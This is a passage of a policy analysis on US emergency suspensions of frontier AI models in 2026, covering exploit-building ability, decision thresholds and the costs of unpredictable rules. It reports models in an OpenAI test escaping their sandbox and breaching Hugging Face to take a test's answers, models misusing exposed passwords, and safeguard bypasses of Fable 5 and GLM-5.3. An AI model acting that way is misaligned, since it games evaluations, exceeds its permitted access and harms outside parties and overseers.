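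According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing the model to the public. They were most worried that it could combine partial exploits into a complete attack. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to the participants in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

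Anthropic expects models like Claude Mythos to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier bug-finding tools did. But it feared the period before then, and wanted the most important systems repaired before similar models became widely available. Simon Willison, a software developer who does not work for Anthropic, thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

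However, Anthropic noticed the jump before release and limited access on its own initiative. Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that abilities can arrive suddenly, but it does little to show that only an emergency order can deal with them. The case for an order is stronger when a danger appears after release because someone has found a way around the safeguards or built better tools around the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes an example from late 2025. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own software around a commercially available model and used the two to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Pre-release tests of the model alone could easily have missed what that combination could do.

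### From a published fix to a working attack

When a software maker publishes a security fix, the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Users stay exposed until they install it, an interval called the patch gap. Attackers used to need scarce experts to work backwards from a fix to an exploit, which gave users some time.

Anthropic tested how quickly Mythos Preview could turn recent fixes into exploits, using flaws the model could not have seen in training. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the model produced its first demonstration attack on the core of Windows within 31 minutes. It built eight full exploits from 21 Windows fixes, the slowest in about 5.7 hours, and another eight from 18 Firefox fixes. Anthropic said its public models could also build some exploits with their safeguards switched off. Companies can't patch that quickly because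 they often have to test a fix to make sure it won't crash their systems, and many fixes require taking a system offline.

By autumn an attacker no longer needed a restricted model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). The model was given fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and had up to 48 hours for each attack. It successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, at a cost of about $1,000 each, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The attacks let an attacker read files on a user's computer once the user opened a web page.

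The same experiment also shows some limits. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, much of it on preparation. The attacks on the latest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models will favour attackers or defenders overall.

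Attackers already move quickly. Digital Today, citing a Google report, described attacks on two programming tools, one that began 20 hours after a flaw became public and another that began less than 10 hours after. Neither figure shows that an AI model carried out the attack.

All this supports the claim that attacks can happen faster than repairs. It says less about how soon harm follows a model's release, and some evidence suggests that serious harm may not follow quickly. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open-weight models. The lack of public attributions is hard to interpret, because victims may take months to discover an intrusion and often cannot tell which model the attacker used.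 Still, if dangerous models reliably caused disasters within days, a capable model with weak safeguards, such as GLM-5.3, should have produced at least one visible case.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

The best-documented harm of 2026 arose during an OpenAI test and did not involve a release or a human attacker. In July the company was measuring the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and turned off the filters it uses in its products. The test environment had no direct internet access.

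According to OpenAI (2026), the models then found a previously unknown flaw in the only software connecting the test environment to the outside, and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might hold the solutions to the test. They broke into its production systems and took the solutions from a database. OpenAI thinks the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

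According to the timeline in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first action that investigators recovered came at 02:28 UTC on July 9, and OpenAI's models had full administrator rights on an outside machine an hour and a half later. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that they carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI identified them as its own on July 21, twelve days after the first recovered action.

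OpenAI's review found that, besides the breach, its models had used exposed passwords to enter four accounts at other services during the same incident and a few more during other tests. In *Locked Down*, an essay on government control of AI, Leicht mentions that Anthropic's models launched cyberattacks from inside AISI's test environments.

These cases show AI agents doing real damage within hours. They fit the argument imperfectly, though, because the harm came before any release, and a power to stop a model's sale would not have applied to an internal test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, likewise wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that public release is no longer the important barrier for harm. If he is right, a government needs some authority over how developers test models internally. On July 23, two members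 of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

A government letter could not have stopped this breach either. Officials would have had to learn of the intrusion, find out whose model it was and contact the company. On the first night, the models took only about 90 minutes to gain full control of an outside machine. Hugging Face's security team detected and contained the attack with help from AI. At most, an order could have prevented another attack by keeping the same models switched off while investigators worked.

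### Which harms are permanent

Hugging Face recovered fairly well. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its passwords and keys, and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Much of the harm from cyberattacks is likewise expensive but repairable. But nobody can make stolen private data secret again, and an attack on a hospital or power grid can kill people. Leicht expects the more serious permanent dangers to come from biology, as developers apply the methods they refined on software to the life sciences.

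A short delay before the release of an open-weight model is especially valuable because a government can lift the delay at any time but cannot recall the files once they are released. A hosted model like Fable 5 can be withdrawn after release, so only what users have done with it in the meantime may be permanent.

A government order can also do irreversible harm. A small company that loses a model for weeks may lose its customers for good, even if the order is later lifted.

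### What the developer knows and wants

A developer knows its model best, but it doesn't see everything that happens around it. OpenAI's security team noticed the strange activity internally, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when the two companies made contact. A week after admitting its role, OpenAI was still adding to the list of affected accounts, and Fortune (2026) wrote that details were coming in piecemeal. In June, Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. Intelligence agencies may also know things they cannot easily share, such as who is behind a customer account.

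Developers have an incentive to keep a model online, because each day offline costs them revenue and gives their rivals an advantage. Outside testers are a limited check. They depend on developers for access, and the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers also reported that their time for testing had shrunk from weeks to days.

However, Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted without an order. Anthropic gave up sales when it held back Mythos Preview. After the breach, OpenAI switched off the research prototype, encrypted it and accepted slower research while it tightened its test environment. Both companies' reputations were at stake, and they may also have expected the government to step in if they did nothing. Leicht thinks that after the June order no sane developer will simply release a frontier model again. If so, a government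 with an emergency power may rarely have to use it, though companies may also give in to unjustified requests.

The premise is only that a developer *may* lack information or motive. An order makes sense only if the government knows more or judges better in that case, which is far from certain. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, put CAISI's staff at roughly 30 people.

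### The pace of ordinary rule-making

Executive Order 14409 called on June 2 for a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 4 that the White House had finished the framework by its deadline, but that officials were still discussing the next steps. Even on schedule, agencies needed about two months to produce a voluntary framework. A binding rule usually takes longer because it requires a draft and public comments, and Congress is slower still. Leicht, writing before the November elections, warned that waiting for the next Congress would leave the executive free to gather power in the meantime.

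Two months is too long to wait when an attack takes 12 hours to build. Slow rule-making is a reason to prepare an emergency power early, but it does not justify an improvised order. A legislature can take its time writing a single law specifying who may act in an emergency, on what evidence and for how long, and officials can then use it within hours. Leicht cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in a hurry after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as a warning against waiting for a crisis to legislate.

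### How much time a restriction buys

An order against one company's model limits access to an ability only until another model offers it. Chinese and American companies publish open-weight models that lag behind the best closed ones, and several groups have measured the gap.

| Who measured | What | Gap behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
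| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months in 2025 |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, on an index of general ability. This gap was only 64 days when Kimi's parameters came out on November 4. It grows by a day each day until the next open release, and had reached 93 days by December 3. Developers may have reached the same score earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true gap longer.

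The gap on cyber skills seems to be wider. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models. AISI had earlier found its predecessor, GLM-5.2, four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks against a company network. AISI considers the second figure less reliable because it is based on fewer tests. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills about equal to those of Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

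AISI warned that these results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview within about four months. According to Blanco, it built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but their finding is consistent with that of Ament and colleagues, who attacked Firefox with GLM-5.3 and never triggered a refusal.

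An attacker who can download such a model has little reason to try to bypass the strict safeguards of a hosted one. A suspension therefore prevents much less harm once an open-weight model has caught up. In June none had. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks that AISI had tested, was at the level of Opus 4.6, which rarely managed to build an exploit. If the Amazon bypass did give access to Mythos's best skills, which is disputed, the suspension denied attackers something they could not get elsewhere. By November 4 at the latest, 148 days after Fable 5's launch, an open-weight model had a higher general score than Fable 5. The 18-day suspension covered about an eighth of those 148 days.

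The value of a few months depends on how defenders use them. Participants in Project Glasswing used theirs to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. They could do this because the restriction still allowed them to use the model. A complete shutdown denies the model to both attackers and defenders, so defenders may be no better prepared when it ends. Hugging Face's team could use open-weight models to reconstruct the July attack, but a security team that relies on a suspended model has to stop or switch models partway through its work. RUSI adds that attention to the most advanced closed models can distract from basic protections, such as proper log-ins and resistance to phishing, which help against an attacker using any model.

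### Acting first or checking first

Suppose a warning arrives and officials must either suspend the model at once or leave it online while they check. The choice depends on four quantities. Each day of suspension causes losses of *C*, including losses to defenders. The danger is real with probability *p*. If it is real, each day the model stays online causes harm of *H*, counting only harm that attackers could not do with another model. Checking takes *t* days and gives the right answer.

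Acting first causes a loss of *C* × *t*, whether or not the danger is real. Checking first causes an average loss of *p* × *H* × *t*. Acting first is therefore better when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *C* is $10 million a day, *H* is $200 million a day and *t* is five days. Officials should act first if they think the danger is more than 5% likely. If it is 10% likely, acting first costs $50 million, while checking first costs $100 million on average. If it is 2% likely, acting first still costs $50 million, but checking first costs only $20 million on average.

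If attackers could do 70% of the same harm with an open-weight model, *H* would fall to $60 million and the threshold would rise to about 17%, so a 10% suspicion would no longer justify a suspension.

The length of the check cancels out of this comparison, but it matters when a shutdown has a fixed cost however short it is, such as the loss of customers who leave for good. If that cost is $60 million and the probability is 10%, leaving the model online during a three-day check has an expected cost of $60 million, compared with $90 million for shutting it down first. With a ten-day check, leaving it online costs $200 million and shutting it down first costs $160 million. Officials who can check a claim quickly therefore have less need to act before they know whether it is true. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review for such claims, in which an agency would test one specific exploit against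 results it already holds from before the release.

A narrower measure changes the answer more than anything else. In this example, the developer can block only the suspicious type of request, which costs $1 million a day and prevents 80% of the harm. The table shows the average cost per day in millions of dollars, excluding the fixed cost.

| Probability that the danger is real | Do nothing | Narrow block | Full suspension |
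|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 2% | 4 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 30% | 60 | 13 | 10 |

The narrow block is worth imposing even when the danger is less than 1% likely, while a full suspension becomes the better choice only when the likelihood is above 22.5%. Officials had no narrow measure ready in June. Having one ready would let them act earlier and on weaker evidence, and still do less damage.

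The formula can also justify too many suspensions. If someone puts the possible harm at $100 billion a day, a probability of one in a thousand gives an expected cost of $100 million, ten times the cost of the suspension. By that reasoning, a government should suspend every frontier model permanently, since no one can rule out a one-in-a-thousand chance. Officials need evidence about the particular model and weakness before they estimate *p*. They may also set it too high, because the public will blame them more readily for an attack than for a company's lost sales. The developer has the opposite bias.

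If officials act whenever the danger is 10% likely, nine of ten suspensions will be false alarms, even if their estimates are accurate. That can be acceptable as long as each suspension costs the same. But suppose each false alarm raises the daily cost of the next suspension by a fifth, because customers trust the restored model less and more of them leave for good. After four false alarms, the cost has risen from $10 million to almost $21 million a day, which is more than the $20 million of harm that officials expect to prevent. At the fifth warning, officials should check before acting, even though the same evidence justified acting immediately at the first. Customers who have arranged a backup model will lose less in the next suspension, but they pay for the backup every day. False alarms could also make warnings rarer if researchers hesitate to report a weakness for fear of shutting down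 a model that their own company sells or uses.

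## What predictable rules are and what their absence costs

Customers can prepare for a suspension only if they know roughly what could cause one and how long it could last. Fable 5 was unavailable by the evening of Friday, June 12, 2026. A software firm deciding the day before whether to move its product to Fable 5 could look up the model's price and Anthropic's terms of use, but not what would lead the US government to suspend the model.

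### Six parts of predictability

*The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, is a classic account of what makes law usable. Fuller describes eight ways an imaginary king fails to make law, and draws a condition from each. Rules should be general, public, prospective (made before the conduct they govern), clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials should follow them. Fuller thought that a system that completely fails any one of these conditions is not law at all, but that most systems meet them to some degree.

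A company that depends on a frontier model needs more concrete criteria to check: a public trigger, a known decision-maker, notice, a time limit, a way to appeal, and equal treatment of rivals. Most of these come from Fuller's conditions, and he saw appeals as one way to hold officials to their own rules. The time limit and the known decision-maker are not on his list, but a business can hardly plan without them.

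| Part | What a customer could have learned on June 11 if the law had included it | What the customer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public trigger | Which findings would lead to a restriction, such as a bypass that allows attacks no other tool allows | No published criteria |
| Known decision-maker | Which office to watch, and whom to ask | The NSA director would classify models; nothing pointed to an order from the Commerce Department |
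| Notice | How long it would have to switch to another model | No minimum |
| Time limit | The longest outage to plan for | No maximum |
| Appeal | Where to object, and how soon an answer would come | The ordinary federal courts, with no special deadline |
| Equal treatment | Whether a rival's similar model carried the same risk | No way to tell |

A time limit would probably have helped a customer most. If the law had capped a first suspension at 14 days, for example, the firm could have asked whether it would survive 14 days without the model. A public trigger would have helped it judge only roughly how likely a suspension was. Amazon's chief executive reported the bypass privately to the Treasury secretary that same Thursday, and no published criteria would have revealed that.

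The Commerce Department's June 12 letter described one procedure, applying for an export licence. But the law firm Miller & Chevalier noted in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* that BIS, the department's export-control bureau, had become slower on average at processing applications. A company could follow the procedure without knowing when it would get an answer.

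The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, tested the order against a similar set of principles and found that it failed on publicity, because the public learned of it from Anthropic. Cato also said the surprise violated prospectivity, the principle that rules should apply only to future conduct. That is debatable, because the letter restricted only what Anthropic did next and did not punish it for releasing the model. Fuller's condition that a rule be possible to obey fits the case better, because the order required Anthropic to shut out foreigners, which the company could do that evening only by shutting out everyone.

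The Cato Institute argued that if advanced cyber abilities justified the order, other developers should have received letters too. The government reportedly answered that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That may well be true, but without a published threshold, neither rivals nor customers could check it.

### Rules and standards

Governments have a reason to leave some requirements open. Louis Kaplow, a law professor and economist at Harvard, explained the trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers settle its content before anyone drives. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a judge decides afterwards what was excessive on that road and in that weather. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work each time somebody has to predict or apply it. Rules are therefore the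 better choice when many people often face the same situation, and standards are better when cases are rare and differ a lot.

Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and each new model differs from the last, which favors a standard over a detailed rule. But every business that builds on a model also has to predict what the government will do, and the cost of legal advice for all of them can make a rule cheaper overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $5 million to write, while under a standard each of ten developers spends $100,000 on legal advice. Counting only the developers, the standard is cheaper, at $1 million. If 10,000 downstream businesses also need advice at $2,000 each, the standard costs $21 million. The rule would cost $7 million even if each of those businesses had to spend $200 on reading it.

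A law can also combine rules and standards. Nobody can specify today which bypass of a future model's safeguards will be dangerous, so the trigger for a suspension may have to remain a standard, perhaps with published examples. The length of a first suspension, the office that orders it and the court that reviews it depend much less on technology, so a legislature could fix them in advance.

Standards usually become clearer with use, because each decision shows how officials and judges understand them. The regulation behind the order sets a standard by letting BIS act on an unacceptable risk, but in June officials published no reasons and no court ruled, so the standard became no clearer. HSF Kramer's lawyers concluded that cooperating with the government may work better and faster than suing. This may be good advice for a single company, but if every company settles in private, the next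 one will know no more about how the standard applies.

### Why firms wait

Unpredictable rules can also cost money even when every model is online, because firms that expect trouble change their plans. Ben Bernanke showed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) that a firm may sensibly postpone a profitable project if it cannot recover the money and expects to learn more soon. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), comparing an opportunity to invest with a financial option, which the owner can use now or keep for later. A firm that invests today gives up the chance to wait for better information, and it should count the value of that chance as part of the investment's cost.

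Suppose a firm can spend $1 million to rebuild its product around a new model. If the model stays available, the firm gets back $1.5 million. If the government withdraws the model, which has a 20% chance of happening, the firm gets back only $200,000. Investing now earns $240,000 on average (80% of a $500,000 gain, minus 20% of an $800,000 loss), so the project is worth doing. But suppose the firm will know in three months whether the government will withdraw the model, and that waiting costs it $100,000 in sales. It can then invest only if the model will stay available, gaining $400,000, and otherwise keep its money. Waiting earns $320,000 on average, which is $80,000 more than investing now.

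If success brought in another million dollars, the decision would not change, because the firm would gain that million whether it invested now or in three months. Waiting would still be $80,000 better. Bernanke called this the bad news principle, because only the possible bad outcomes affect the decision to wait. A government that wants firms to build on frontier models therefore cannot rely on the models' profitability. It would do better to limit the worst case or settle the uncertainty sooner.

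The result also depends on how much money the firm would lose in a withdrawal. If it could reuse most of its work with another model, so that a withdrawal cost it only $100,000, investing at once would earn $380,000 on average and waiting would no longer be worthwhile.

Waiting makes sense for a customer only if it will eventually learn whether the risk has passed. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the June controls if circumstances changed, so customers had no date by which they would know. A cautious firm in that position may never build on the model. Certainty alone does not produce investment either, because a firm that knows it will lose the model will not build on it.

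### A known delay against a surprise outage

The same reasoning helps compare two burdens that a government could place on a new model. Under the first, a publicly known rule makes the developer wait 30 days before launch. Under the second, the model launches immediately, but there is a 10% chance that the government will later shut it off for 20 days without warning. The outage averages only two days, so the second burden looks fifteen times lighter.

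A hypothetical firm's drafting software earns $15,000 a day on an older model and would earn $20,000 a day on the new one. All figures are invented, and the table gives them in thousands of dollars.

| Cost to the firm | Known 30-day delay | 20-day outage, no fallback | 20-day outage, tested fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost earnings | 150 | 400 | 100 |
| Refunds and penalties | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Emergency engineering | 0 | 200 | 20 |
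| Customers who leave for good | 0 | 1,100 | 80 |
| Total if it happens | 150 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Average cost, given its probability | 150 | 200 | 20 |

During the delay, the firm keeps selling its old product and loses only the extra $5,000 a day. It promises customers nothing before the launch date, so it owes no refunds. During an outage without a fallback, the whole product stops and the firm loses $20,000 a day, but these lost earnings are only a fifth of the total cost. Most of the cost comes from broken promises to customers, about 15% of whom leave, and the firm loses a year's earnings from them. Averaging the days hides these differences. The outage risk costs the firm $200,000 on average, a third more than the delay.

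The average also does not reflect the risk of bankruptcy. A firm with $1 million in the bank can pay for the delay, but one outage would cost twice what it has.

Rasser similarly contrasts the "known, priceable cost" of a scheduled review with losses that have no clear upper limit. The example supports him only under certain conditions. For a firm that can fall back on its old model within hours, the outage risk costs $20,000 on average, and the 30-day delay would cost more than seven times as much. A review before launch also can't rule out an emergency afterwards. For the firm without a fallback, the delay pays for itself only if the review cuts the chance of an outage from 10% to 2.5% or less.

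### What customers lost in June

The June shutdown was closer to the milder case in the table, because customers had barely begun to build on Fable 5 and, as Fortune (2026) reported, could still use Claude Opus 4.8.

Legion, a San Jose company whose software helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, nevertheless described its losses as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Its developers include Canadian nationals working in Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). On June 23 Legion asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, and it signalled that it would also ask the judge to block enforcement during the case. The complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), referred to Legion's "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5.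 The contract did not protect that access, because Anthropic had to obey the government whatever it had promised.

Legion argued that no statute gave the government this power. As Rasser explains, it relied partly on the Berman Amendment, which keeps informational materials outside the president's emergency economic powers. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used this doctrine in February to strike down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers. The argument could have shaped AI regulation well beyond export controls, but Legion dropped the suit before the judge ruled. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said afterwards that the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and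 without process", according to her firm, Spencer Fane.

A company that asks a court for urgent help has to show irreparable harm, so Legion had a strong incentive to emphasize its losses, and its filing is weak evidence of how much money customers lost. It is better evidence that the order affected people nobody had suggested were a security risk, including Legion's Canadian developers. Gizmodo quoted Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, who asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, "like OpenAI". He would have had an answer if the government had published a rule and applied it equally to every company.

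Multinational companies had a different problem. If Anthropic had found a way to restore Fable 5 for Americans only, each customer would have had to keep its foreign staff from using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises companies to find every internal tool and automated process that could send a request to the model, including any that switch to the newest version automatically. It also recommends working out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the model through those tools, in the United States or abroad, and recording when the company cut off access and what it used instead. The guide does not show how many companies followed this advice or what they spent. Anthropic did prepare for such checks. According to HSF Kramer, it changed its privacy policy during the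 shutdown to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality.

The shutdown also interrupted security work. The Next Web reported that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when it lost access to them. A rule with an exception for official testers would have avoided this with little downside.

### Did customers switch?

OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models from different companies, has some data on switching. In *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blogger added up its traffic by vendor. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before Fable 5 came out, 20.7% in the launch week and 17.6% in the last full week of June. Over the same month, the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose to 6.7%. The blogger concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's customers.

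The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a capable and much cheaper model, around the same days, so it would probably have gained users anyway. Google's share fell by 3.2 points over the month and that of the Chinese company DeepSeek by 6.8, though neither had to withdraw a model because of the government. Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points from its level before the launch. Because total traffic was growing, Anthropic's traffic rose from roughly 4.6 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) before Fable 5 existed to about 5.6 trillion in late June. Most of what it lost was usage it had gained from the launch. The blogger also put GLM's starting share at zero, but the daily figures in the same post imply nearly 2%.

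OpenRouter is also an unusual market. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Chinese models already held the top four places there in the week of the shutdown. Price explains much of their lead, since a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's best model and $50 from Fable 5. A later commentary in Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's tokens at about 12% but its share of spending at roughly half. A shift in tokens may therefore involve very little money.

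Revenue gives a better picture of the effect on Anthropic. Zhao Ying (赵颖) writes in *AI商业模式遭冲击？*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report from August, that the withdrawal clearly slowed the company's revenue growth in June. The slowdown was brief. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that annualised revenue, a month's revenue projected over a year, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter.

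OpenAI did gain on Anthropic over the summer. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) reports that OpenAI was catching up by August in data from Ramp, a payments company that tracks AI spending at more than 70,000 American businesses. But the analysts and investors in Zhao's account mostly attributed the shift to Fable 5's high price. They thought worries about another restriction had faded since the relaunch, and customers now cared more about price and performance than politics. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, did name one government-imposed obstacle, the data-retention requirements attached to Fable 5. Mowshowitz also mentions data retention, along with customers' dislike of several other Claude models.

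The measured effect of the shutdown on Anthropic is therefore a weak month followed by strong growth. These figures do not cover projects that firms never started, where investment theory predicts much of the harm. For example, if a firm decided in July to keep its old software, Ramp's data would not show that decision as a loss.

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors of possible "material revenue losses", but Business Standard's report links that phrase to the Pentagon's blacklisting and the president's February order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models, not to the June shutdown.

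Many of the claims people made in June were forecasts. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic and the government would make up within 48 hours and clash again six weeks later. He also expected a chilling effect on research and thought OpenAI would hesitate before its next release. The controls lasted 18 days, and in October the prospectus still described a repeat as possible. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July and its revenue jumped, though the government had asked it to limit the model's initial release. The forecasting company FutureSearch expected the order to hurt Anthropic's planned share sale more through disclosure than through lost demand, and lowered its estimate of the chance of a sale by late May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It correctly predicted that Anthropic would have to disclose the order as a risk.

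### Responses in Europe and Asia

Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. After the order, according to Gordon, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. OpenAI is also an American supplier, subject to the same export law. Sung Kim, founder of the South Korean AI start-up Upstage, called for his country to become as self-reliant as it could. He sells Korean models, and the government had already set up a competition to develop them.

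Shares in Knowledge Atlas, better known as Z.ai, rose more than 30% in Hong Kong on the Monday after the shutdown. The company had just released GLM-5.2, so investors may have been reacting to the model as well as the order. Z.ai saw an opportunity in the shutdown and posted that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

RUSI connected the order to a wider push in Europe for AI that does not depend on the United States. The European Commission had just announced a package on technological sovereignty, and a group of British companies including BAE Systems planned what they called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. Projects of this size take months to prepare, and RUSI was writing within days of the order, so the order can't have prompted them, though it probably strengthened the case for them.

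RUSI also compared the American approach with the European Union's. Published articles of the AI Act let the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. The American threshold is classified, and the government had not published the details of its testing framework at the time of the order. European customers therefore cannot look up what would lead the US government to cut off the model.

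Suppliers can offer some reassurance themselves. After the American tariffs of April 2025, Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. Anthropic made no such promise and chose to negotiate.

Most of the larger claims about allies are still predictions. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring options" from other countries until Washington clarified its criteria. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expected the order to help Chinese open-source models spread. Rasser writes that allies are already "routing around the United States", but the examples from June are mainly statements and plans. It would be much stronger evidence if an ally cancelled a contract or moved a government system to another supplier.

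### Hedging, evasion, ageing rules and self-interest

Customers can do much to protect themselves. In the outage example, a tested fallback reduces the average cost from $200,000 to $20,000, so the firm should be willing to pay up to $180,000 for it. Many large companies seem not to have set one up. The Fortune commentary described the typical enterprise as having signed one contract in 2024 and sent everything through it since. One could fairly conclude that firms should pay for their own fallbacks before they ask the government to change the law.

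But setting up a fallback takes more than opening a second account. Greenberg Traurig warned that before switching, a company may have to check its promises to customers, its data-handling rules and its industry's requirements, and test the new model. A law firm or hospital cannot do all this in an afternoon. A second supplier also helps less if the government might restrict both. If two suppliers each face a 10% chance of an outage, the chance of losing both at once is about 1% if the risks are independent, but close to 10% if one discovery leads officials to restrict every comparable model. Customers cannot tell which case applies unless they know what triggers a restriction. The most reliable fallback is an open-weight model running on the customer's own machines, so unpredictable orders push customers towards the kind of model that a government can't recall in an emergency.

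The stronger arguments for secrecy concern evasion. If officials publish the exact test that leads to a restriction, a developer can train its model to score just below the limit. Long notice before a shutdown would also give attackers time to use the model. These arguments apply only to the details of the test and the length of notice. Officials can publish the kinds of harm that would justify an order and keep the test questions secret, as examiners publish a syllabus but not the exam. Attackers gain nothing from knowing which office signs an order, when it expires or where a company can appeal.

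Early rules may become outdated, as a computation limit would have with o1-mini, but that worry also applies mainly to the trigger. A new model that is better at hacking does not make a 14-day limit on a first suspension wrong. The limit could still be too short if checking a model takes longer than lawmakers expected, so the law would need a way to extend a suspension based on new evidence.

Companies may also ask for certainty when they want leniency. Legion's lawyer called for "clear, enforceable rules of the road", but the company wanted the court to end the order, which would have left no rule in its place. Anthropic's position is harder to dismiss because it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. One test of such a company's sincerity is whether it would accept a clear rule that went against it. For example, a published rule could suspend any model for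 two weeks once officials confirm a bypass that produces working attack code. Under that rule, Fable 5 might well have gone offline in June anyway, but its customers would have known when it would return.

Vague rules do not protect the public from company influence either. Rasser points out that the June order began with a private report from one company's chief executive to a cabinet secretary. RUSI adds that without a shared standard, each developer has to negotiate with the government alone, and a developer that has recently fallen out with the government has little power to refuse. A company with good connections may prefer that arrangement to a published rule, even if it says it wants certainty.

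## Voluntary review, approval and legal duty in the rules of 2026

No American statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. But in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a model it had planned to offer to everyone, and OpenAI did. A review is voluntary in practice only if the developer can decline it and launch anyway without serious consequences. If officials can use other powers to hurt the company, it will wait for their consent much as it would under a licensing law.

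### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

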